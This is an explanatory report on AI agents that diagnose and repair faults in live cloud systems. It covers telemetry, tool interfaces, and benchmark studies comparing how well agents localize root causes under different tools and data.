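# Observability and action interfaces for AI agents on live systems

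## Agents on live systems, and the two meanings of observability

Companies that run large online services employ site reliability engineers to keep the software working and repair it when it breaks. In the past few years, these companies have started to hand parts of this job to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. A live system, also described as "in production", is software that serves real users while the agent works on it. How well an agent repairs a live system and how much harm it can do depend on what it can see, what it can change, and what record it leaves for the people who are responsible for the service.

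### How an incident runs

An incident is a failure that somebody has to respond to. *Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds* (Shetty, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides an incident into four stages. The first is detection, when a monitoring program or a customer raises an alert. In triage, the incident goes to the engineering team best placed to handle it. Diagnosis follows, often with several rounds of back-and-forth between engineers, and then mitigation, which is any action that restores service.

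Diagnosis involves finding where a problem started and what caused it. Localization identifies the component that contains the root cause, which is the originating fault rather than the symptoms it produces elsewhere. Engineers distinguish the root cause from its symptoms because a fault's effects can spread to other components. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a suite of staged failures for testing agents, uses the classic terms for this process. A fault (a bug, a broken disk, a wrong setting) causes errors (abnormal behaviour inside the system), and unhandled errors spread until users notice a failure. For example, a payment page may fail because a database two services away has run out of disk space, in which case time spent investigating the page itself is wasted.

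Engineers can mitigate a failure before they know its cause. For example, an engineer who restarts a program with a memory leak restores service for the day without learning anything about the leak. The stages also overlap in practice, because a failed repair is evidence about the cause.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineers diagnose from telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. Suppose that payments start to fail at a ticket agency (the agency and its figures are invented). A log is a written record of an event:

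```
14:07:31 ERROR payment-service: no answer from database after 5 s (order 88213)
```

A metric is a number measured over time:

```
failed payments per minute    14:05: 2    14:06: 3    14:07: 41    14:08: 187
```

A trace is the path of one request through several services, with the time spent in each:

```
POST /buy-ticket             5,040 ms   failed
  frontend                   5,040 ms
    booking-service          5,020 ms
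      seat-service              12 ms   ok
      payment-service        5,000 ms   failed
```

The log line records one lost order and a reason for it. The metric shows that the trouble began at about 14:07, but not why. The trace shows that the request passed through the frontend (the part of the system that customers' browsers contact) and the booking service, that the seat service worked normally, and that the payment service is the place to look next.

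None of this data exists by default. The application's own code must emit the traces, metrics and logs, according to the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes telemetry. Programmers therefore have to add this code, called instrumentation, before anything goes wrong. An agent can't look up a quantity during an incident if it was never recorded.

### Kubernetes and kubectl

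Kubernetes, which Clark and colleagues describe as the dominant platform in modern production, runs many programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each program sits in a container, a package that also holds whatever the program needs to run. Kubernetes groups containers into pods and restarts those that crash. Engineers write down the state they want, including which programs should run, in how many copies, and with how much memory. They also write down environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts, such as the address of another service. A large application consists of many small services that use these addresses to call one another. The largest application in the SREGym suite has 40 services, and companies such as Uber and Netflix commonly run thousands.

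Engineers control a cluster with a command-line program named kubectl. `kubectl get pods` lists the pods and their condition, and `kubectl logs` prints what a container has logged. `kubectl set env` changes an environment variable, and `kubectl delete` removes resources. Engineers thus use the same program to inspect the cluster and to change it, and the two uses are not always easy to separate. Clark and colleagues sorted their agents' kubectl commands into reading and writing, and counted `exec` as reading, although `exec` runs whatever command the caller supplies inside a container, and that command may well change something.

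### The agent's loop and the Model Context Protocol

A language model alone only produces text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program that sends it a description of the problem and a list of tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back so the model can pick its next call. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the program reaches a limit on time or cost. After the initial description, the agent learns about the incident only through tool outputs. Many of its calls only read information. In the SREGym tests, agents ran an average of about 19 to 28 reading commands with kubectl before the first one that changed anything.

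Developers used to write the connection between model and tools afresh for each data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a single open standard in place of those custom connections, and it has become the common way to expose tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange. A server stands in front of the logs, the cluster or some other resource, and a client inside the agent's program talks to it:

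1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the parameters that the tool accepts. A log server might offer `search_logs`, with the parameters `service` and `minutes`.
2. The model sees the list and selects a tool.
3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments, say `payment-service` and `15`.
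4. The server runs the search and returns the result, which the client passes to the model.

Some errors come back by the same route. If the model writes a date in the wrong format, the server returns a message describing the mistake, and the model can correct the call and try again.

A `tools/call` request to read a log has the same form as one to delete a database; only the tool behind it differs. Servers may attach notes on how a tool behaves, but clients must treat those notes as untrusted unless they trust the server. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. Anyone who wants stricter controls on writing than on reading has to build them into the tools, the permissions or the client.

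The protocol is widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the project's main development kits. In the same announcement, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a company that sells tools for querying telemetry, says agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This figure comes from a vendor in a launch post and covers only one company's customers, but it suggests that agents already read telemetry routinely.

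### Seeing the system, seeing the agent, changing the system

OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to understand a system's internal state by examining its outputs. Before agents, there was little doubt about which system this meant, but now it could be either the live system or the agent working on it.

Observability can refer to the ticket agency's software or to the agent working on it. How well the agent can see the software depends on the telemetry and on the reading tools, which the agent uses to observe the system without meaning to change it. An engineer who wants to know why the agent restarted a database needs the agent record, which is the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and stated reasons.

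The two kinds of observability are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. In the same paper, Shetty and colleagues want agents to have access to the application's "traces" and want a person or a judging model to evaluate the agents' "traces", meaning the steps the agents took. A system can have one kind of observability without the other. An agent may have excellent telemetry but leave no record of its work except a changed setting, or it may record every step of an investigation in which it had almost no telemetry to read.

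What the agent can change depends on the action interface, the commands or tools through which it can alter the system, and neither kind of observability covers this. Broad shell access is the most permissive interface. It lets the agent run arbitrary commands, limited only by its credentials and the environment they run in. A wide tool is somewhat narrower, since it accepts any command of one large command-line program, such as `kubectl` or Microsoft's `az`. A restricted action set is the strictest, allowing only a fixed list of named actions with typed parameters, such as "restart this service" or "add this many copies". The autonomy level is a separate choice about how many of the four steps (monitoring, investigating, approving and acting) run without a person. A company can, for example, combine broad shell access with a human who approves every command.

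Shetty and colleagues likewise list observability and controls for actions as separate requirements for a testing framework, but they note that even to detect a fault, an agent may have to run test suites, which puts load on the system it is examining. Observation and action also overlap in the SREGym suite's tools. The suite provides metrics, logs and traces through a separate protocol server for each, and another server accepts any kubectl command, whether it observes the cluster or changes it.

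### An online shop without CART_ADDR

One SREGym problem uses a demonstration shop. Shoppers' browsers contact the frontend, which contacts a cart service. OpenTelemetry's *Cart Service* says this service stores the items users put in their carts. The frontend gets the service's address from an environment variable, CART_ADDR. The researchers removed this variable from the frontend. Nothing crashed, but requests to the cart began to fail. In the terms above, the failing requests are the symptom, the frontend is the correct localization, and the missing variable is the root cause.

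Clark and colleagues show one run by each of two agents. Stratus, a research agent built for incidents and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first listed the pods, which were all running. It then inspected the product catalogue, an unrelated service, and found a memory limit of 20 MiB, which looked suspiciously low. It changed the catalogue's settings with `kubectl set`, but CART_ADDR was still missing and the run failed.

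Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4, started with the traces of requests to the cart. These requests failed while every pod was healthy, which suggested a problem with the connection between services rather than a crash. Codex read the frontend's environment variables, saw that CART_ADDR was missing and restored it with `kubectl set env`, after which the shop recovered.

Both agents only read from the system until the last step, when each made its change with the same kubectl subcommand. The action interface therefore does not explain the different outcomes, since Stratus could have run the command that repaired the shop. Stratus could also have found the evidence, because it has purpose-built tools for querying traces, whereas Codex has to find the telemetry databases and write its own queries. Stratus failed because it looked in the wrong place, took the first plausible oddity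 for the cause, and stopped searching. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inspected the frontend in any of its runs on this problem, so this was more than one unlucky run. Claude Code focused on the tracing infrastructure instead. The reported success of Codex is a single run with a different model, which is too little evidence to rank the agents.

The other meaning of observability is being able to see what the agent did, which matters after the run. Anyone can follow the two runs step by step because the researchers kept the agent records. With only the shop's telemetry and settings, an engineer would have seen a new memory limit on the catalogue and a cart that still failed, but not how the new limit was supposed to fix the cart.

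### Why a live system differs from a coding sandbox

Giving a service memory it did not need is a minor mistake. But Stratus could also run `kubectl delete`, and with a worse hypothesis it might have removed the catalogue. Coding agents mostly work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a project, where even a deletion like that would matter little because no customer uses the copy and the programmer can throw it away and start again.

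A wrong command on a live system affects customers immediately. Shetty and colleagues cite an estimate that a single hour of downtime during one major outage cost Amazon about $100 million. Engineers therefore ask about an action's blast radius, meaning how much of the system it can damage if it is wrong. Where they can, they start with a dry run, a request that reports what an action would do without doing it.

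The system also keeps changing while the agent works. Traffic rises, pods restart, and a reading from five minutes ago may no longer hold. Clark and colleagues argue for testing agents on running systems because an engineer issues a command, waits for it to take effect, and watches the result before deciding what to do next, which is impossible with a frozen snapshot of telemetry. Some failures also continue after their original cause has gone. In a retry storm, a brief overload makes requests time out, the services send them again, and the repeated requests keep the system overloaded.

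Some actions also can't be undone. An engineer can restore a deleted environment variable in seconds if somebody knows its value, but can't recover a database whose only copy was deleted, or the orders that customers abandoned while the cart was broken.

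## What logs, metrics and traces can show about a fault

An agent can tell two causes of a fault apart only if they leave different records in the data it can read. Suppose payments at a ticket agency fail either because the database has run out of disk space or because the network connection to it has dropped. In both cases the payment service waits five seconds and logs the same line, "no answer from database". An agent that has only this log cannot tell which cause is responsible, however well it reasons. The database's disk-usage metric would distinguish them, because it would be at 100% if the disk were full and at a normal level if the connection had dropped.

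Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds in the light of evidence, makes the condition exact. Let r be what the agent has read, and let A and B be the two causes:

```
P(A | r)     P(r | A)     P(A)
--------  =  --------  x  ----
P(B | r)     P(r | B)     P(B)
```

The last fraction is the odds of A against B before the agent reads anything. For example, full disks may be more common than dropped connections. The middle fraction compares how likely each cause was to produce this record. If it equals 1 for every record the agent could obtain, reading the records doesn't change the odds, and the agent can only guess the more common cause. Sometimes the agent can create a new record, for example by sending the database a test message.

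The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the agent also has to find the record that differs and know what the difference means.

### What each kind of telemetry separates

Metrics are the easiest telemetry to collect. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking likely root causes, uses metrics of traffic, errors, response time and saturation (how much of its processor or memory a service is using). Monitoring programs can gather these without changing a service's source code. But metrics combine data from many requests, so they don't show what happened inside each one.

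Some faults therefore show up only in a trace. Suppose that a booking at the ticket agency used to take 300 ms and now takes 500 ms. The booking service asks the seat service, which takes 200 ms, and the price service, which takes 300 ms, and it used to ask both at once. Perhaps a programmer's change now makes it ask one after the other. Or perhaps it still asks both at once but then waits 200 ms for a lock, a mechanism that lets only one request at a time use some shared data. The metrics are the same either way: the number of calls is unchanged, the seat and price services are as fast as ever, and booking is slow. Nothing has failed, so there are no error messages in the logs. The traces differ:

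```
calls in sequence                 waiting for a lock
booking-service    0-500 ms       booking-service    0-500 ms
  seat-service     0-200 ms         seat-service     0-200 ms
  price-service  200-500 ms         price-service    0-300 ms
                                    (no call)      300-500 ms
```

Other faults need the words of a log. If the company that processes the agency's card payments starts refusing connections, the cause may be an expired certificate or a changed password. The metric counts the same failed payments in both cases, and the trace ends in the same failed call. Only the log line contains the text "certificate expired". (Programmers can attach error text to a trace as well, but then they have in effect put a log line inside it.)

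Some faults have causes that appear in none of the three, because nobody instrumented the code that misbehaves. *PRAXIS* (Cui, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes a product database that began to return empty responses. The recommendation service kept repeating its request, and the code that did this produced no error logs or error traces. The only sign was an alert that the recommendation service was slow, which a slow calculation inside that service could also have caused. The researchers' agent found the loop by reading the source code and followed it to the database, where it found a storage failure. A comparison agent did not find the precise cause.

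The faults that researchers choose for an experiment heavily influence which telemetry looks most useful. Pham and colleagues caused 270 failures in three demonstration applications. On an 11-service shop, they gave CIRCA, an older statistical method, one kind of telemetry at a time. It ranked the faulty service first in 67% of cases from metrics, 36% from traces and 7% from logs. But every fault in the test strained a machine's resources or the network, which metrics measure directly. CIRCA also works on numerical series, so it can use how often a log message appears but not what the message means. A test that used expired certificates and wrong passwords instead might well have reversed the order of the three kinds of telemetry.

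### How evidence goes missing

Even a well-monitored application has services that emit no traces, which Pham and colleagues call blind spots. In the default versions of their three applications, 4 of 11, 11 of 11 and 37 of 64 services had no tracing. A method that maps the application from traces can't identify these services.

TORAI, their own method, does not use the map. It calculates how many standard deviations each series of measurements moved from its normal average during the failure, then groups services with similar scores before ranking them. On the application without any traces, it ranked the faulty service first in 84% of cases and in the top three in 96%. Metrics and logs can evidently substitute for missing traces when the fault shows up in them. However, TORAI gives a missing source a score of zero, the same score a healthy service gets, so a service whose faults would show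 only in uncollected traces looks healthy.

A missing field can cause similar problems. If each log line carries the identifier of the request it belongs to, an agent can go from a failed trace to the relevant lines. Without the identifier, it has to match lines to the trace by service and time. At 50 requests a second, a five-second window contains 250 requests. Engineers can add the identifier only by changing every logging statement in the source code, which they can't do without access to that code.

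Sampling can also hide evidence of a fault. Storing every trace of a busy service is expensive, so companies often keep a random fraction. If a company keeps one trace in a hundred and a fault affects 50 requests, the chance that it keeps none of those 50 traces is 0.99^50, or about 60%. An agent would then find only traces of requests the fault didn't affect. Some systems wait until a request has finished and keep the traces of slow or failed requests, but they can still miss a request that quickly returns a wrong answer.

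Metrics have gaps too, since monitoring programs read them at intervals. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, checked 70 staged faults from OpenRCA, a public collection of recorded failures with metrics taken every 60 seconds. None of the faults began exactly when a reading was taken, and the median gap between a fault's start and the nearest reading was 14 seconds. If two services fail ten seconds apart, both may first look abnormal in the same reading, so the metrics won't show which failed first.

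Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose that the ticket agency's database logs a full disk two seconds before the payment service logs its first error. If the database machine's clock is three seconds fast, the database's entry gets the later timestamp, and the payment service appears to have caused the database's fault. Traces are partly protected from this because each step in a trace records which step called it.

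### Why the loudest symptom is often elsewhere

A failure usually spreads from a service to its callers. Each caller holds memory and connections while it waits for an answer, and becomes slow, so its own callers start to wait. Alerts tend to go off at the frontend, where users notice the trouble, even if the fault is several calls away. Retries spread trouble in the other direction by adding load to the services being called. Services that never call each other can also fail together because they share a machine.

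Engineers deal with this by combining sources. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought*, interviewed 15 developers and reliability engineers and worked through an example in which a request from one copy of a shop's frontend times out. The trace shows delays only in the branch that goes through the recommendation service. The metrics of the frontend, the product catalogue and the machine barely change. Those of the recommendation service change clearly, and earlier than those of the single pod that appeared in the trace. Logs from two other pods of the same service also show trouble, so the fault isn't confined to one pod. The engineers correctly identify the recommendation service as the source. The researchers' label for the fault is corrupted network packets in that service.

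Zhang and colleagues built an agent system that follows the trace in the same way, with a separate agent for each step of the request. They report accuracy about 7.5% above the next best method on three public datasets. They define a failure as a request that takes more than 100 times the normal average, which suits a method that starts from traces. Gopal and Krishnan ran an earlier system from the same group on their own 70 faults, and it named the right component in 8. In 26 of the 70 cases the fault was in a machine, and machines don't appear as steps in a trace.

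Blaming whatever went wrong first can also mislead an agent. Gopal and Krishnan's agent was originally instructed to follow this rule. On a second set of 78 faults, it solved 11 with the rule and 19 after they deleted it, and the median error in its estimate of when the fault began fell from 700 seconds to 34. They explain that the faults followed each other so closely that the half-hour of data for one often began with lingering effects of the previous one. This was a single run, and few production systems suffer a new fault every half-hour, so the size of the effect may be specific to this dataset. The rule also depends on timestamps, which are often wrong.

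### Missing evidence and misread evidence

When an agent gets the cause wrong, the telemetry may have lacked the evidence or the agent may have misread it. Gopal and Krishnan tried to distinguish the two. Each OpenRCA case comes with half an hour of telemetry, around 2 GB, which is far too much for a model to read. So they computed the abnormal metric readings in advance and gave a GPT-5.2 agent these readings and tools for searching the logs and traces. The agent had to name some combination of the faulty component, the kind of fault and the start time to within 60 seconds. It got all the requested details right in 17% of the 70 cases.

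A second agent, also on GPT-5.2, then received the correct answers and looked for evidence leading to them. It judged each part of each answer separately:

| Part of the answer | Correct | Wrong, evidence present | Wrong, no evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Kind of fault | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, the agent had evidence it could have used in most of the cases where it failed. In one case, the shipping service had read 2,410 MB from disk, about 155 times as much as the checkout service. The agent noted "very large fs reads" in the shipping service but dismissed it because its trouble seemed to start later, and blamed the checkout service instead.

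These figures probably overstate how much the agent could have known. An auditor who already has the answer can find a chain of evidence leading to it even if the same evidence fits another cause equally well. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge that their audit shows only that a supporting record existed, not that it ruled out other causes. Two reliability engineers who checked 30 of the judgements largely agreed with the auditor, but they had seen the answers too. Most of their disagreements with each other were about processes that had stopped, because one engineer took a jump in memory and file activity as the sign of a restart and the other did not.

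Even when two causes leave different records, a reader who doesn't recognize the difference can't use it to tell them apart. Gopal and Krishnan had a model turn the audit reports into 158 rules, most of them about which pattern of readings indicates which fault. With these rules, the agent solved 28 of the 78 cases in the second set, up from 11, and the gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. With rules the model wrote from only the names of the faults and metrics, the agent solved 15. The difference between 15 and 28 suggests that the gain came from experience with this particular telemetry, although that comparison narrowly missed statistical significance. The two sets of faults came from near-identical deployments, so the rules might be much less useful elsewhere.

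Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, studied the reasoning itself. They had six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, make 48,000 attempts to diagnose 300 faults from two applications, one of them the OpenRCA shop that Gopal and Krishnan used. To simplify the task, they turned the telemetry into short alerts and supplied a map of the dependencies between components. All six models were given the alerts and the map and answered in a single pass, and five also worked as agents that could query both. Each attempt called for three guesses. The best model had the right component and the right kind of fault among its guesses in 36% of cases on the easier application and 9% on the harder one, while random guessing would score 6% and 0.4% respectively.

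The researchers sorted the mistakes they found into 16 types:

| Area | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of faults | misreading what a metric measures; blaming the component that reports a symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence against that copy; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| General reasoning | inventing evidence; getting events in the wrong order; claiming unsupported causal links; relying on weak evidence; fixing on one hypothesis early; invalid inference; self-contradiction |
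| Conduct of the investigation | keeping a belief after evidence has refuted it; treating imagined tool results as real; endless speculation; repeating steps without progress; arithmetic errors |

GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 of the runs with these types. Four mistakes were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on one hypothesis, repeating steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily and keeping refuted beliefs. A run with any one of these was at least 45% less likely to be correct than a run without it. This is only a correlation, since a hard case may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Still, the pattern fits the case of the online shop without CART_ADDR, where Stratus settled on a low memory limit and stopped investigating.

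These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages would be out of date for a frontier model. But GPT-5.2 also did badly on the same OpenRCA shop in Gopal and Krishnan's tests, even though most of the evidence was available to it.

### What source code and change history add

An agent can use source code to work out which records each possible cause of a fault would leave, including a cause that would leave none, like the silent retry loop. Unlike telemetry, the code can't show what happened, because it is the same whether or not a fault occurs.

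In *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues measured what agents lose without access to source code. The test environment is an online shop with 19 services written in 13 programming languages, which produced more than 50 GB of telemetry over six days. The 1,079 tasks vary in how precise the initial report is, how late somebody notices the problem and how many faults overlap, and some tasks contain no fault. Five frontier models could query the live telemetry and read the full source code. According to a summary by Traversal, the company whose researchers led the work, the best model found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents at medium difficulty. On the hardest tasks, where the report was as vague as "users are reporting site issues", it scored 10%. Removing access to the source code lowered every model's score by 9 to 16 percentage points, and the models generally proposed false causes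 more often.

Traversal sells an AI product for finding root causes, so it has an interest in general models scoring low. In its summary, it argues that better general models won't be enough without purpose-built systems. This interest is less likely to have skewed the comparison with and without code than the headline scores, because the same models were tested on both versions.

Cui and colleagues found that giving an agent access to code may help little by itself. They staged 30 incidents, most caused by faults in code or configuration, and compared an agent that had only telemetry with the same agent plus tools for finding and summarizing code. With GPT-5 Codex, the telemetry-only agent named the faulty service in 11% of attempts, and the agent with code tools did so in 8%. With o4-mini, the figures were 12% and 15%. PRAXIS, the researchers' own system, reached 74% and 70% on these two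 models.

PRAXIS works through the code in small steps, using a map of the dependencies between services and, for each service, a map of the connections between blocks of its program. The model starts at the block that best matches the error, reads it with its neighbours, and either moves to a connected block or stops. It then labels the service as the origin of the failure, a symptom or unrelated, and goes on to the services that this one depends on.

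It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the code. PRAXIS also makes the whole investigation more orderly, and the baseline agent did so poorly that almost any structure might have helped. PRAXIS did not help every model. With Mistral Medium 3.1, it named the right service in 23% of attempts, compared with 22% for the telemetry agent. The benchmark also favours code by design. Code-level diagnosis matters most for incidents that operational actions, such as restarting a service or returning to an earlier version, fail to resolve. Cui and colleagues cite research in which these made up about 24% of production incidents.

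Change history shows whether a fault began soon after a release. If payments began to fail at 14:07 and somebody released a new version of the payment service at 14:05, the release may well be the cause. An agent can rule out a bad release of that service if nobody has changed it for a month. Timing becomes weaker evidence as a company grows. With 1,000 services that each release once a day, a release happens every 86 seconds on average, so almost every incident closely follows one, and the agent still has to connect the change to the failure. Cui and colleagues give their agent a record of recent deployment changes together with all its other data, so their scores don't measure that record's separate contribution.

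Records of past incidents can also help, since the same kinds of faults recur. *Inquest* (2026) describes an agent that receives a problem report, logs and source code and can also search the project's resolved incidents. In terms of Bayes' rule, past incidents mainly inform the odds before the investigation starts. The test counts a diagnosis as correct if the agent gives a high rank to the files that engineers changed in the repair, but the paper notes that a repair may also touch files unrelated to the cause.

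### Whether more telemetry always helps

Agents do not always ignore irrelevant telemetry, so adding more may make their diagnoses worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that a long record dilutes the few facts that matter, and that models given such a record settle on a vague or early hypothesis.

Riddell and colleagues withheld one kind of alert at a time from models diagnosing faults. Without metrics, accuracy in naming the faulty component typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, accuracy in identifying the kind of fault fell by as much as 13 points. But without traces, accuracy on the full diagnosis usually rose, by up to about 7 points. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

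That result doesn't mean engineers should switch off tracing. The models in this experiment already had a map of the dependencies between components, which is much of what a trace would have shown them. The researchers had also reduced the traces to alerts, so a model couldn't follow a single request the way Codex did in the shop without CART_ADDR.

Pham and colleagues' results suggest that whether a method can cope with more data depends partly on how it combines its sources. On the application with no tracing, CIRCA ranked the faulty service first in 74% of cases when given only metrics, but in 1% when given logs as well. TORAI, given the same metrics and logs, ranked it first in 84%. On the largest application, TORAI ranked the faulty service first in 74% of cases with metrics and logs, and in 77% when traces were added. Adding traces also raised the share of cases in which it placed the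 faulty service in the top three from 84% to 92%.

Adding a new kind of data seems to help more than adding more of the same telemetry. Cui and colleagues give PRAXIS only the 40 most recent log entries and report that including more made no significant difference to accuracy. Gong and colleagues found that every model they tested did better with source code, presumably because the code helped separate causes that looked equally likely from the telemetry alone.

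Companies can filter telemetry before the agent reads it, but a filter may remove the one record that matters. Gopal and Krishnan audited 70 cases and found only one with no evidence for any part of the answer. In that case, the fault made a shop's cart service resend network packets. The researchers' filter used a single threshold for the whole cluster, and the count of resent packets on the machines that hosted the cart service never crossed it.

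## How much analysis the reading tools should do for the agent

A filter that discards telemetry before the agent reads it does part of the diagnosis. Teams that build agents for incidents have to decide how much more of the diagnosis their tools should do. They can give the agent all the data and let it write its own analysis programs, or build a tool that returns a ranked list of suspected causes. A tool that does more analysis saves the agent work, but the agent then depends on the tool's methods and may not see the readings behind the results.

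*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options for root cause analysis (RCA) into four kinds. With code only, the agent has a Python interpreter, the incident's metrics and a map of the services, and has to program every calculation itself. Metric access tools look up the metrics the agent asks for and can average them, but don't check whether a value is unusual. Evidence analysis tools do check, using tests such as a standard one that flags any reading more than three standard deviations from its normal average. Other tests look for the moment when a series changed.

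Diagnosis tools go further and list likely causes of a problem. Some simulate a random walk that starts at a service with symptoms, follows the connections between services, and sometimes jumps back to the start. The services it visits most often rank highest. Another tool adds up the scores from several methods by fixed rules.

Suppose the ticket agency's database fills its disk and payments start to fail. The four kinds of tools would give the agent something like this (the figures are invented):

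```
code only           a Python prompt with all the metrics loaded

metric access       database, disk usage, every 3 minutes from 14:00:
                    71%  84%  100%  100%  100%

evidence analysis   payment-service, response time:
                    14 standard deviations above normal since 14:07
                    database, disk usage:
                    9 standard deviations above normal since 14:06

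diagnosis           1. database           0.81
                    2. payment-service    0.64
                    3. booking-service    0.22
```

Here the evidence analysis tool lists the payment service first because it measures only how unusual each reading is. The agent still has to work out that the full disk caused the slow payments. The diagnosis tool has the map of the services, so it can work this out itself, though it may be wrong.

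### A controlled test of the four kinds

Luo and colleagues changed only which tools the agent could call, keeping the task, data and step limit the same. They used 375 failures from RCAEval, a public collection of staged faults, with 125 from each of three demonstration applications: Online Boutique (12 services), Sock Shop (15) and Train Ticket (64). Each failure was a processor, memory or disk fault, a network delay, or network packet loss.

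The agent had to submit a ranked list of suspected services and name the kind of fault. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the service at the top of the list is the true one:

```
                    cases with the faulty service ranked first
top-1 accuracy  =  --------------------------------------------  x  100%
                                    all cases
```

A run that ends without a valid answer counts as wrong. Guessing at random would score about 8% on Online Boutique and under 2% on Train Ticket.

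The researchers tried eight combinations of tools with Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest of their four models:

| Tools | Top-1 localization | Kind of fault correct | Seconds per case | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 85.4% | 41.4% | 88.6 | 50,400 |
| Metric access | 52.7% | 24.3% | 51.4 | 53,700 |
| Evidence analysis | 68.8% | 44.4% | 52.8 | 142,900 |
| Diagnosis | 82.8% | 45.6% | 35.8 | 22,800 |
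| Metric access and evidence analysis | 64.0% | 47.3% | 57.1 | 111,600 |
| Metric access and diagnosis | 83.6% | 47.6% | 39.9 | 45,000 |
| Evidence analysis and diagnosis | 78.2% | 48.6% | 40.0 | 79,000 |
| All three | 78.0% | 49.0% | 48.8 | 95,100 |

The code-only setup was the most accurate at localization, but it beat the diagnosis tools by only about 10 cases in 375. The diagnosis tools took less than half the time and tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write). They also put the correct service among the top three more often, in 96.2% of cases compared with 93.6% for code only.

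Metric access did worst, although it gave the agent the same underlying data as code only. This is probably because a program can check every metric in one loop, whereas an agent with lookup tools has to choose what to look up. On Train Ticket, where a case has about 200 metrics, the agent with only metric access never considered the faulty service in 30.1% of runs, compared with at most 2.4% on the two small shops. Adding diagnosis tools to metric access reduced the share on Train Ticket to 4.3% and raised top-1 accuracy there from 28.3% to 79.2%.

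### Why extra tools can make a diagnosis worse

Extra tools can make an agent less accurate, even though it can ignore them. When Luo and colleagues added evidence analysis tools to an agent's diagnosis tools, top-1 accuracy fell from 82.8% to 78.2%. The diagnosis tools gave the same top suspect with and without the extra tools in 99.9% of the pairs of runs on the same case that could be compared, so they had not become worse.

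The difference came from what the agent did with that suspect. Sometimes the tool's top suspect was wrong and the agent corrected it. Sometimes it was right and the agent overrode it with a wrong answer:

| Tools | Wrong suspect corrected | Right suspect overridden | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2.7% of runs | 4.2% of runs | -1.5 points |
| Metric access and diagnosis | 5.3% | 5.8% | -0.5 points |
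| Evidence analysis and diagnosis | 3.8% | 9.3% | -5.5 points |

In 1,000 runs with diagnosis tools alone, the agent corrected 27 wrong answers and made 42 right ones wrong. With evidence analysis added, it corrected 38 and made 93 wrong. The net loss therefore grew from 15 answers to 55, which accounts for 4.0 of the 4.6 points lost. The agent's net effect was negative in every row, so a simple program that ran the diagnosis tool and reported its top suspect would have localized these faults better. This may partly be because all the faults disturb the metrics directly, as in Pham and colleagues' test, which suits statistical tools.

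Metric access did less harm because the agent usually called the diagnosis tool first, then checked the suspected services by looking up their metrics. With evidence analysis, the agent started 91% of runs from a list of the most abnormal metrics, which often pointed to a different service from the one the diagnosis tool named.

One Train Ticket case shows how this goes wrong. The fault was a network delay in the authentication service. The diagnosis tool ranked that service first, but the evidence analysis tool ranked a memory metric of the payment service highest. The agent looked for processor or memory trouble in the authentication service, found none, decided its slowness must be a symptom of something else, and blamed the payment service. A network delay would not normally cause processor or memory trouble, so finding none was no evidence that the fault was elsewhere.

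Evidence analysis did help on one of the three applications, Online Boutique, where adding it to the diagnosis tools raised top-1 accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%. On Sock Shop, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 80.5%. When the agent rejected the diagnosis tool's suspect and chose the most abnormal service instead, it was right in 79% of cases on Online Boutique but in only 5% on the other two applications. Online Boutique and Sock Shop are nearly the same size, so size does not explain the difference, and Luo and colleagues do not name a cause. A company can't tell in advance which of these applications its own system resembles, so it would have to test the tools on its own faults.

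Under Bayes' rule, a reading helps separate two causes only if one was more likely than the other to produce it. Ranking evidence by how abnormal it is doesn't account for this. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend tools that look for counter-evidence or rank readings by how well they separate the possible explanations. One of their own diagnosis tools instead collects observations that support whichever suspect the agent proposes. When that suspect was wrong, the agent kept it after 83% of calls to the tool.

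### Weaker models and ready-made tools

The good result for code only depends on the model. The researchers ran four sets of tools on three older and weaker Qwen models as well, and these are the top-1 accuracies:

| Model | Code only | Metric access | Metric access and evidence analysis | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 29.3% | 59.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6% | 45.2% | 49.9% | 54.0% |
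| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 45.0% | 63.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 52.7% | 64.0% | 78.0% |

Only the three weaker models did better with every set of ready-made tools than by writing their own code, and Qwen3.7-Plus did worse with every set. Ready-made tools help a model a lot if it writes poor analysis programs, but they limit what a model that writes good ones can choose to compute.

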